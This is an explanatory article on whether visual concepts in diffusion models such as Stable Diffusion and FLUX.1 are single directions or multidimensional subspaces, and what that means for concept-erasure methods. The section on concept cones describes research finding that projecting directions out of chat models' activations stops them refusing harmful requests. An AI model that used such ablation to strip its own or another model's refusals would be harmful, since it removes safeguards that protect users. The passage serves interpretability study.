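# Whether visual concepts in diffusion models occupy a single direction or a multidimensional subspace

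## What does it mean for a diffusion model to hold a concept as a direction?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, whose weights have been public since 2022, is the most studied. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, is newer and has a different architecture. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, that include nudity, the work of living artists and photographs of private people. Concept erasure tries to stop a model from producing a given concept by changing the model or the way it samples. A concept here is anything recognisable that an image can show or lack, such as nudity, Van Gogh's style or one person's face.

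A diffusion model represents prompts and images internally as lists of numbers, or vectors, and many erasure methods assume that adding a concept moves a vector along one fixed line. If that is right, erasing the concept only requires finding the line and cancelling any movement along it. If the concept spreads over several independent directions, cancelling one of them leaves the rest in place. A diffusion model has several kinds of vectors, so judging the assumption requires knowing which kind it is about.

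### From prompt to picture

Training starts from a clean image x₀ and spoils it with random noise. In the notation of Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, the image after t steps of noise is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t grows, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise; the network predicts the noise, which gives a rough estimate of the clean image; the sampler moves a little way towards that estimate, and the cycle repeats over many steps. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

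A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, one for each token position (a token is a word or a piece of a word). These vectors, called text embeddings, stay the same through all the denoising steps.

The noise predictor takes in text embeddings through cross-attention layers. Each location in the image produces a query vector. Each token's text embedding c produces a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c, where W_k and W_v are learned weight matrices. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the location receives. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an erasure method for Stable Diffusion, describes the keys as determining where in the layout something appears and the values as determining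 what appears there. This distinction is only approximate, but it explains why so many erasure methods edit only these two matrices.

One more step makes the prompt count for more. In classifier-free guidance the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt's embedding e_p and once with the embedding e_∅ of an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the results:

ε_θ(x_t, t, e_∅) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, t, e_p) − ε_θ(x_t, t, e_∅)]

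A guidance scale s above 1 makes the image follow the prompt more closely than the plain prediction would. The bracketed term is the difference between a vector with the content and one without it, and nearly every method of finding a concept direction starts from a similar difference.

### The places where a concept can sit

A representation is the vector that the model computes at some particular place, and researchers have looked for concepts in at least five.

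- The text embedding exists before there is any image. Chen and colleagues do their erasure here.
- The cross-attention values are the text embedding after W_v, and every cross-attention layer has its own W_v.
- In Stable Diffusion and most earlier models the noise predictor is a U-Net, which shrinks the image features to a small grid and then expands them again. The activations at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, are a favourite place to look. *CASL* (2026) uses them because skip connections, the shortcuts that carry detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half, do not feed that layer directly.
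- FLUX.1 has no bottleneck. It is a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that pass image and text vectors along together. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 19 blocks with separate streams for image and text and 38 with a single stream. At a resolution of 1024 by 1024 the image stream holds 4,096 vectors of 3,072 numbers each. With no obvious middle to choose, they measured which block mattered most for the attributes under study and settled on the last of the 19.
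- The weights themselves can carry a concept, in the sense that a small change to a weight matrix can add or remove it.

A concept may not have the same dimension in all five places. Multiplying by W_v is linear, so if a concept moves a token's embedding within two dimensions, it moves that token's value within two at most. The text encoder before it and the image layers after it are nonlinear, so they can turn one dimension into several or several into one. An artist's name might be close to a single vector in the text embedding and still cause changes in palette, brushwork and subject that vary independently in later layers. Layers of one U-Net also differ. Wei and colleagues give each layer its own projection because they say shallow layers mainly carry textures and edges, while deeper ones carry more abstract content. A figure for "the dimension of nudity" therefore means little unless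 it specifies the model and the place where it was measured.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

A direction is a vector whose length does not matter, and it is convenient to scale it to length one and write it u. The dot product u·x (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how far x extends along u. Projecting out u means subtracting that much of u from x:

x' = x − u(u·x)

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting the component of x along u gives x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of u and x' is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so x' has no component along u. The component of x perpendicular to u is unchanged.

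A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, and its dimension is the number of independent ones: one for a line, two for a plane. With k unit vectors at right angles to each other, projecting out the subspace just repeats the subtraction:

x' = x − u₁(u₁·x) − u₂(u₂·x) − … − u_k(u_k·x)

or x' = x − UUᵀx, with the vectors as the columns of a matrix U. If the directions overlap, this would subtract the shared part twice. For that case Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, use the general form x' = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ]x, where the columns of V are the raw directions, I is the identity matrix and the middle factor corrects for the overlap.

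Researchers usually derive the directions from contrastive prompt pairs, in which the two prompts differ only in whether they name the concept. Subtracting one prompt's representation from the other's gives a difference vector for each pair. Averaging these vectors always yields exactly one direction, whereas singular value decomposition (SVD) can show how many directions they fill. SVD takes the difference vectors as the rows of a matrix and returns a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value. The square of that value is the total squared length of the rows along that direction.

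Suppose that embeddings have only three entries and that four pairs give the differences (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). Their average is (3, 0, 0), a single direction that leaves out the variation in the second entry. The SVD of the matrix whose rows are these differences gives the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with singular values 6, 2 and 0. The squares are 36, 4 and 0, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total squared length and the second for 10%. The matrix has rank 2, which means that its rows span two independent directions.

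Projecting out (1, 0, 0) from the four differences leaves (0, 1, 0) twice and (0, −1, 0) twice. These remainders cancel in the average, but they make up a tenth of the squared length. The number of dimensions we count depends on the threshold, because one dimension is enough to reach 90% of the squared length but reaching 95% takes two. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the remaining tenth belongs to the concept or comes from how the prompts happened to be worded.

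### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is older than image generators. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, the offset from "man" to "woman" was close to the offset from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern wording to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". The survey is mostly about language models, but its criticisms also apply to diffusion models.

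One criticism of the hypothesis is that it has a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that are not directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can only be tested for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset. Their strongest example is a small network that learned to play Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations reached 62–75% accuracy when they labelled pieces as black or white, and 99% when they labelled them as "my piece" or "your piece". The first classifiers did worse because the researchers had defined the feature wrongly. A word like "nudity" could easily fail to match a diffusion model's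 features in the same way.

The other complaint is that "linear" covers several different claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three of them for vision models. The first is that a classifier can use a flat boundary to separate images with a concept from images without it. The second is that the concept corresponds to a consistent direction. The third is that the vector for a composite, such as a red cube, is the sum of the vectors for its parts. Linear separation is common in modern models, but it does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept. Lee and colleagues point out that a successful classifier also does not prove that the model uses the information to produce its output. Erasure has to change the output, so it needs the stronger claim that the model uses this information.

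Butt and colleagues list work on image generators that has looked for directions in the bottleneck, the text embedding, other activations and low-rank weight updates (changes to a weight matrix that involve few independent directions). They observe that the activation methods all use the same operation, x' = x + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α is an adjustable strength. In their own measurements on FLUX.1, they found that intermediate states of an attribute, such as wavy hair between straight and curly, often lie off the straight line this operation follows.

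Chen and colleagues write the one-direction assumption out as an equation for the text embedding of the i-th prompt that names a concept c:

e_i = α_i v_c + o_i + κ_i

Here v_c is a single vector shared by all the prompts, α_i is its strength in prompt i, o_i represents the object the prompt describes, and κ_i is everything else. The subspace view replaces α_i v_c with a sum over several vectors, whose strengths can vary independently from prompt to prompt. Most of the evidence bears on whether more than one vector is needed.

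### An early success: h-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) made the idea attractive for diffusion models in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They used U-Net models, each trained on one kind of image, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. Without changing the weights, they added a vector, Δh, to the bottleneck activations during early denoising, when the broad content of the image takes shape. They named the space of these activations h-space. To find Δh for smiling, they adjusted it until the change in the image, as measured by CLIP, matched the change in text from "face" to "smiling face".

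A Δh fitted to one photograph also made other faces smile. Scaling it changed the strength of the smile, and a negative scale pushed the expression the other way, even though the fitting had not used negative scales. Adding the vectors for two attributes produced both attributes. Averaging Δh over 20 images, and then also over the denoising steps, gave almost the same pictures, while random vectors of the same length changed little. We would expect these results if "smiling" were a direction.

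Each denoising step combines an estimate of the clean image with a term that points back towards the noisy one. Kwon and colleagues let Δh affect only the estimate, because shifts of the predicted noise in both parts nearly cancel. Haas and colleagues later let Δh affect both parts and still got the edits, though they were weaker, so the linear behaviour does not seem to result from Kwon and colleagues' restriction. Haas and colleagues also found directions more simply, by averaging the difference between bottleneck activations of images with an attribute and images without it. On the face model they used, those activations form 512 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, or 32,768 numbers at each denoising step, and a few labelled examples were enough to find a direction for smiling.

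Their directions also affected attributes they were not meant to change. Adding the glasses direction raised CLIP's score for glasses by 0.32 and its score for old age by 0.68. After they projected the other attributes' directions out of it, the increases were 0.38 and 0.13, although the effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

It is unclear how far this carries over to erasure from Stable Diffusion. Kwon and colleagues wrote that h-space in latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion still needed research, and that their edits seldom changed overall style or peripheral objects. The bottleneck also does not determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped its activations between two faces, traits such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed in place. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) has since reported that, in a latent diffusion model, the h-space activations of different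 artists' styles form clusters that stay well separated as noise increases. This separation does not establish whether each style occupies one direction or many.

A single vector that produces a smile is enough to add one, but removing smiling requires accounting for every vector that produces it. The h-space experiments did not look for other such vectors.

### Why the number matters

If an erasure method removes fewer directions than a concept occupies, the model can still produce the concept through the directions that remain. Chen and colleagues show this with earlier methods for erasing Van Gogh's style. After erasure, prompts that named one of his famous paintings but not the painter still produced images in his style. Chen and colleagues attribute this to blocking keywords rather than removing the whole concept, and they respond by projecting out a larger subspace.

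Enlarging the erased subspace can damage harmless content, because harmful and harmless concepts partly share their representations. Wei and colleagues describe a trade-off in methods that balance erasure against preservation, where protecting harmless content too little lowers image quality and protecting it too much leaves the erasure incomplete. Projecting out k directions removes, on average, k/768 of the squared length of a randomly oriented vector in 768 dimensions, which is 0.13% for one direction and 6.5% for fifty. Real prompts are not random vectors, and Chen and colleagues built their method on the observation that text embeddings have a low-dimensional structure. If the embeddings of harmless prompts are concentrated in the same few dimensions as the concept, projecting out fifty directions can remove far more than 6.5% of their squared length.

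## What would show that a concept needs more than one dimension?

"The dimension of the concept" has at least four meanings. It can be read as the number of directions that a projection-based erasure method has to remove. The meanings all give the same number when a concept is a single straight line, but they can all differ otherwise.

- The span dimension is the number of independent directions in the difference vectors from many contexts, such as contrastive prompt pairs about beaches, paintings and hospitals. It is the rank, or effective rank, of the matrix that has those vectors as rows.
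- The guarding dimension is the smallest number of directions that one must project out before no linear classifier can tell representations with the concept from representations without it. ("Guarding" is the usual word in this literature for hiding a label.)
- The generation dimension is the smallest number of directions whose removal stops the model from producing the concept, whatever the prompt.
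- The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates that specify a position within the set of the concept's representations, which may be curved. A position on a circle takes one number, an angle, although the circle needs a plane to lie in.

Designers of erasure methods need to know the generation dimension. Measuring it takes many generated images, while measuring the span or guarding dimension takes only vectors, so designers may be tempted to use one of those instead.

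### One direction hides any yes/no label

The guarding dimension is the only one of the four with a general theorem. Give each representation x a label z, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A linear classifier scores x with a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls the label linearly guarded if no such classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss penalises wrong or unsure answers, and the definition covers every loss that is convex in the score, including the one logistic regression minimises.

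A label is linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, exactly when the representations with the concept and those without it have the same mean. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is never lower than its loss at the class mean. If the two class means are equal, the classifier therefore can't do better than it would if every example were at that one point, where a constant guess is already optimal. The proof of the converse assumes that a constant guess is optimal and derives that the means are equal.

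Equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between representation and label, because for a yes/no label

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the proportion of examples with the concept, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the means with it and without it. The right-hand side is a single vector. The covariance therefore has rank one, or rank zero if the means already coincide, and projecting out μ₁ − μ₀ is enough to guard the label. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already proposed this step, which they called mean projection, and had found that it worked.

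The guarding dimension of a concept with k labels is at most k − 1, whatever the images look like. It is therefore at most one for any yes-or-no label, whether the label is for nudity, Van Gogh's style or an odd number of clouds. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions from the language model BERT to hide 18 part-of-speech tags. Sorting images into five categories of nudity and undress instead of two raises the maximum from one to four without changing the model. If removing one direction leaves a linear classifier for a yes-or-no label at chance on the data used to find that direction, the result is therefore not evidence for the one-direction assumption.

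### Three modes with one average

Suppose a concept has three equally common modes. In some three-dimensional part of the representation, neutral prompts are at (0, 0, 0) and the modes are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average offset points along (1, 1, 1)/√3. Projecting out that direction moves the first mode to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the others move in the same way. The three remainders add to zero, so the mean with the concept now equals the mean without it, and the label is linearly guarded. But each remainder has length √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = √(2/3), so each mode keeps about 82% of the length of its original offset.

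The model's later layers determine what it generates from these vectors. Suppose it depicts a mode whenever the representation extends more than half a unit along that mode's original offset. After the projection, every mode still extends 2/3 of a unit, so the model would still produce all three. Projecting out a different single direction can stop one or two modes but never all three, because the three extensions always add up to 2, so at least one is 2/3 or more. Projecting out two directions can stop all three. If we project out the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), every mode moves to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and extends only 1/3 of a unit along its original offset. The model would then produce none of the modes, although a linear classifier could still separate them perfectly from neutral prompts.

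A circle gives a different set of answers. If the concept's representations lie on a circle of radius 1 around the neutral point, their average offset is zero, and the label is linearly guarded before anyone has removed anything. Applying the same rule for generation gives these dimensions:

| Shape of the concept | Span | Guarding | Generation | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points along one straight line from neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
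| Three modes on perpendicular axes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Circle centred on neutral | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

(Three isolated points have intrinsic dimension 0 because there is nowhere to move within the set.)

Even "no linear classifier can tell" is ambiguous, because it depends on how errors are counted. After we project out the average offset of the three modes, a classifier can flag every vector whose first entry is below −1/6. It catches the second and third modes and none of the neutral prompts, so if half of all examples are neutral, it is right 83% of the time. The theorem still holds, because a convex loss also counts how far an error lies on the wrong side, and the missed mode lies twice as far out as the two that the classifier catches. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about measures based on ranking. An earlier definition of guarding, from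 *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the more common label. By that definition, all three directions must be removed, since a threshold can pick out any mode that remains away from the neutral point. The same three modes therefore have a guarding dimension of one under the published definition based on convex loss, and three under the one based on accuracy.

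The number of dimensions a concept appears to need also depends on the contexts tested. Ravfogel et al. pointed out that after a dataset of biographies is guarded against gender prediction overall, a classifier can still recover gender among the nurses. He et al. examined the same effect in image embeddings. They applied LEACE to one attribute of face photographs in embeddings from four vision models, including CLIP. In all four, they could still detect that attribute among photographs that shared a second attribute. In chest X-rays, they could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their remedy equalizes the mean embeddings with and without the attribute within each of two groups, and it removes up to two directions instead of one.

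The same reasoning extends to any number of contexts. Making the means equal in each context requires projecting out each context's mean difference, so the number of dimensions to remove is the number of linearly independent differences. If each context is a single contrastive prompt pair, this number is the span dimension. The guarding dimension of a yes/no concept can therefore range from one (or zero) up to the span dimension, depending on how finely we divide the contexts. The fine division is more relevant for erasure, because a user types one prompt in one context and never sees the average over contexts.

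### Why repeated removal can overcount

Before LEACE, a popular way to hide a label was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats on what is left until no classifier beats guessing. The number of rounds looks like a measurement of dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues read it that way when they applied INLP to word vectors and concluded that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

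"Null It Out" gives some evidence that one direction is too few. It labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier at first separated the two groups perfectly, and it still reached 80.7% accuracy after ten hand-picked difference vectors, including the he–she difference, were projected out. Ten rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds lowered it to 49.3%.

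But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments, mean projection guarded gender by removing a single direction, while INLP had to remove 10 to 15. The gap is wider for parts of speech. For comparison with their 17 dimensions, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP on BERT. This removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

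The two methods differ in which direction they remove. Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the points are Gaussian, with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't distinguish them by itself. But it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so the best classifier uses it to cancel some of that noise. The classifier's direction is the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference of the means, which is proportional to (1, −0.8). This classifier is right about 95% of the time.

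INLP would project out (1, −0.8). This leaves each point's position along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1), where the class means are still 0.94 standard deviations apart. A new classifier gets 68% right, so INLP runs a second round and removes the only direction left, giving a count of two dimensions and erasing all the data. Mean projection removes (1, 0) instead. This leaves the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can do better than chance.

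Haghighatkhah and colleagues identify another problem with the support vector machine, the classifier that INLP used for word vectors. The points on the facing edges of the two classes determine its direction, which therefore may not reflect where most of the data lie. Means have the opposite weakness, since a few outliers can pull them away from most of the class.

LEACE equalizes the class means, as mean projection does, but changes the vectors less. In the example with correlated coordinates, setting the first coordinate to zero moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second, which also carries no information about the class, and the mean squared distance falls to 1.36. In general, LEACE rescales the data so that the variance is equal in all directions, projects out one direction, and reverses the rescaling. The guarding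 dimension is still one, so the choice between the two methods affects the damage to other content but not the dimension count.

Some of INLP's extra rounds may have served to hide gender within each profession, such as among nurses or among professors, as well as across all the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single profession, and they used 300 rounds on BERT's vectors. The dataset has 28 professions, and by the covariance argument, 28 directions are enough to make the two genders' means equal within every profession.

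Neither method completely removed gender from the word vectors. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and, in the replication by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection. The nonlinear layers of a diffusion model may also be able to use content that no linear classifier can detect.

### When several directions make one feature

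A span dimension of three could mean that one concept has three dimensions, or that three concepts share a name. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a definition that distinguishes these cases. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

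- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. "Breed of dog" would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible. The three modes form a mixture, so by this definition they are three one-dimensional features. A circle is irreducible. However we rotate it, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent. The circle also does not break up into lower-dimensional parts.

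Real data seldom satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a two-dimensional feature comes to each of them. For separability, they rotated the axes to find the angle at which the two coordinates share the least information. For mixtures, they found the narrow band that contains the most points, because a mixture has many points near zero along some axis. They searched for candidate features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. When they intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found evidence that the models use them to calculate, for example, which day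 comes a given number of days after another.

Circles like these refuted the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but each still lies in a plane, and projecting out that plane removes it. Engels and colleagues call them "linear" in this sense. An eraser meant to remove all three modes also has to act on the directions they span, whether or not the modes count as one feature. Reducibility matters more for erasing only part of a concept. If the modes are separate features, a designer can erase one and keep the others, but an irreducible circle can't be divided this way. It is less clear what the definition implies for a style or a person's identity, which may be a point in a larger space.

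The measured singular values of prompt differences cannot establish that a concept is irreducible. They depend only on the sums of squares and products of the vectors' entries, and for any dataset there is a Gaussian distribution with the same averages of those squares and products. A Gaussian distribution can always be rotated so that its coordinates are independent. Slowly falling singular values therefore show that the differences fill many directions, but those directions may belong to many independent features.

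### Concept cones

A direction can account for a lot of squared length without affecting a model's output. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead defines dimension by the effects of interventions. It studies how chat models refuse harmful requests, a behaviour that earlier work had traced to a single direction. To count as a refusal direction, adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out must stop refusals while leaving the answers to harmless requests unchanged. The researchers used gradient descent to search for directions with these properties, rather than averaging differences between prompts.

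A concept cone extends the requirement to a whole region. It consists of all vectors of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone has to meet both requirements, including the combinations of basis vectors. Negative coefficients are ruled out because they could weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested cones by sampling 256 directions from each. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and within the Qwen family this happened sooner in smaller models.

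A five-dimensional cone shows that many directions work individually. It does not imply that five directions have to be removed, because by definition projecting out any one direction in the cone should be enough to stop refusals. The counterpart of the generation dimension could therefore still be one. To show that one direction is too few, researchers have to remove the best single direction they can find and check whether the behaviour persists.

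Perpendicular directions can also interact. Wollschläger and colleagues found that projecting out one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the nonlinear layers in between had mixed them. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if projecting out either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this test. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, projecting out more of them together reduced refusals further, with diminishing returns after four. Combining average-difference directions from different layers brought no improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from removing more directions.

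The same tests could be run on a diffusion model. A candidate direction would have to strengthen the concept in generated images when added, weaken it when projected out, and leave images from unrelated prompts unchanged. To show that the concept needs more than one dimension, we would also have to find that removing several directions gets rid of the concept in images where removing the best single direction does not.

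### Controls

Removing any directions may change a model's behaviour, so experiments need a comparison with removing random ones. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 0.69. In another experiment, using INLP to remove gender from word vectors raised their correlation with human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the vectors had improved. Mean projection left the correlation at 0.373, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues reproduced INLP's increase by adding random projections, so the increase did not depend on removing gender.

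Text embeddings have low-dimensional structure, so most random directions in the full 768-dimensional space barely overlap with the prompt embeddings and may be too lenient a comparison. A better control uses directions from the subspace that harmless prompts occupy, chosen to remove the same share of the embeddings' squared length as the concept directions.

Held-out contexts are necessary because noise also adds dimensions to the measured differences. Twenty difference vectors with 768 entries will almost always have rank 20, even if only one direction belongs to the concept. It is therefore better to find the directions in some contexts and measure how much of the differences in other contexts they capture. Classifiers also need held-out data, because a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 500 examples in 768 dimensions. LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data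 it was fitted on. He et al. calculate that, on new data, the remaining squared difference of means grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. In their experiments, they kept all photographs of one person on the same side of each split. With prompts, it makes sense to hold out whole objects and settings, because rewordings of one prompt are too similar to count as separate contexts.

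The third control is to shuffle the pairs. A contrastive prompt pair is meant to cancel everything except the concept. If we match each concept prompt with a neutral prompt from a different context, the differences will also include the contexts, and their squared length should spread over more directions. If the differences from the true pairs are spread almost as widely as those from the shuffled pairs, the true pairing has not cancelled the contexts, and the extra directions may represent contexts such as beaches and hospitals. Swapping the two prompts within randomly chosen pairs would not work as a control, because each swap only reverses the sign of a row in the difference matrix, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

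One can measure how much variation comes from wording alone, which shuffling does not reveal, by using pairs in which both prompts lack the concept and differ only in phrasing. In the earlier example with four pairs, the differences had an average squared length of 1 along the second direction. If neutral rewordings also give about 1 along that direction, the variation there is not evidence that the concept has a second dimension.

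## How many dimensions do contrastive prompt sets reveal?

SVD of the text embeddings of a set of prompts can yield one dimension or almost as many as there are prompts, depending on several choices that have little to do with the concept. Chen and colleagues found a single dominant direction for Monet's style and another for airplanes, but all their prompts named the concept, and prompts with no concept in common could produce a similar spectrum.

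### From prompt pairs to a number

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Write N contrastive prompt pairs, such as "a painting of a harbour" and "a painting of a harbour by Monet", with a different scene in each pair.
2. Run both prompts through the text encoder and keep one vector from each.
3. Take the SVD of the N difference vectors, which gives singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …
4. Choose a threshold, such as 95%, and take the smallest k for which σ₁² + … + σ_k² reaches that share of the total.

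Step 2 requires choosing which vectors to subtract, because the encoder outputs 77 per prompt. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vectors for "a painting of a harbour" are identical in both prompts and their differences are zero. At the next position, one prompt has "by" and the other has the marker that ends a prompt, so subtracting position by position would compare unrelated tokens. Taking the vector at each prompt's end marker avoids this, since that vector depends on all the words. But the cross-attention layers receive all 77 vectors, and the concept may have a different dimension at "Monet" than at the end marker. We could also stack every position as its own row, but then a single pair contributes dozens of rows, and the rank can exceed the number of pairs.

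Centring can change which direction dominates. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row before factorising the matrix, while a plain SVD does not. The first section's example had four differences, (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) twice each, with 90% of their squared length along the first axis. After centring, they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), with all of their squared length along the second axis. PCA on difference vectors therefore describes how the effect of adding the concept varies between contexts and omits the average effect.

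The number of pairs also affects k, by an amount that depends on the threshold. Suppose a concept is a single direction, so every difference is the same vector of length 1 plus noise from the wording. Suppose the noise also has length 1 and points in a random direction in the 768-dimensional space. The first singular direction then carries just over half of the total squared length, and the noise spreads almost evenly over the others. With a threshold of 50%, k is 1, but with a threshold of 95%, k is about 18 for 20 pairs and about 80 for 100 pairs, so the concept seems to have more dimensions as we write more prompts. The participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, counts dimensions without a threshold and gives about 3.5 for 20 pairs and 3.9 for 100. It varies much less with the number of pairs but is still above the true value of 1, so it doesn't replace a test on held-out contexts.

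### The evidence for one direction

Chen and colleagues argue for a single direction as part of designing SAFER, their erasure method for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ChatGPT to write prompts that all name the concept but otherwise vary, such as different objects painted in Monet's style. They had no neutral prompts to subtract, so the rows of their matrix are the prompt embeddings themselves. They model each embedding as e_i = α_i v_c + o_i + κ_i, where only v_c is common to all the prompts. The object terms o_i and the leftover terms κ_i vary independently around zero. They conclude that both vanish from the expected covariance, which would leave only the concept's rank-one term.

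This derivation contains a mistake. If the objects in prompts i and j are independent, the dot product o_i·o_j does average to zero. But o_i·o_i is a squared length, which can't average to zero unless the objects never vary. In the matrix of dot products between prompts, independence therefore clears the entries off the diagonal and leaves the ones on it. If the three parts are uncorrelated, the 768-by-768 matrix that determines the directions has the average

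E[e eᵀ] = E[α²] v_c v_cᵀ + Cov(o) + Cov(κ)

The last two terms can have any rank up to 768, so we have to measure whether v_c dominates. The derivation also can't reveal a second dimension in the concept, because the equation includes only one vector for it. A style with two vectors whose strengths vary independently would add a second term to the covariance.

Chen and colleagues measured the spectrum for prompts about Monet's style and for prompts about airplanes. In both cases the first component accounted for most of the variance, far more than the second. They then projected out one component at a time from prompts for Van Gogh's style. Projecting out the first removed the style but kept the main object in the picture. Projecting out the second or a later one left the style in place to varying degrees.

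This experiment is better evidence than the spectrum because it measures an effect on images. The first component is evidently necessary for the style when a prompt names Van Gogh. But the experiment can't rule out that later components carry some of the style, since removing the second component leaves the first intact.

### What else the first component contains

Prompts that all name a concept usually have other things in common, such as their length, their sentence pattern and words like "painting". Suppose that embeddings have four entries. The first represents content common to all prompts, the second represents the concept, and the last two represent the object. Four prompts that name the concept have the embeddings (8, 4, 2, 0), (8, 4, −2, 0), (8, 4, 0, 2) and (8, 4, 0, −2). Their neutral counterparts are the same except that the second entry is 0. SVD gives these results:

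| Rows of the matrix | First direction | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Concept prompts, not centred | (0.89, 0.45, 0, 0) | 95% |
| Neutral prompts, not centred | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 94% |
| Concept prompts, centred | an object direction | 50% |
| Concept minus neutral | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 100% |

Without centring, the SVD mostly returns the mean of the prompts. Only a fifth of the first direction's squared length comes from the concept, even though that direction looks dominant, and the neutral prompts have almost the same spectrum. Centring doesn't help, because every row contains the concept and subtracting the mean removes it along with everything else the rows share. Isolating the concept requires subtracting the neutral prompts instead.

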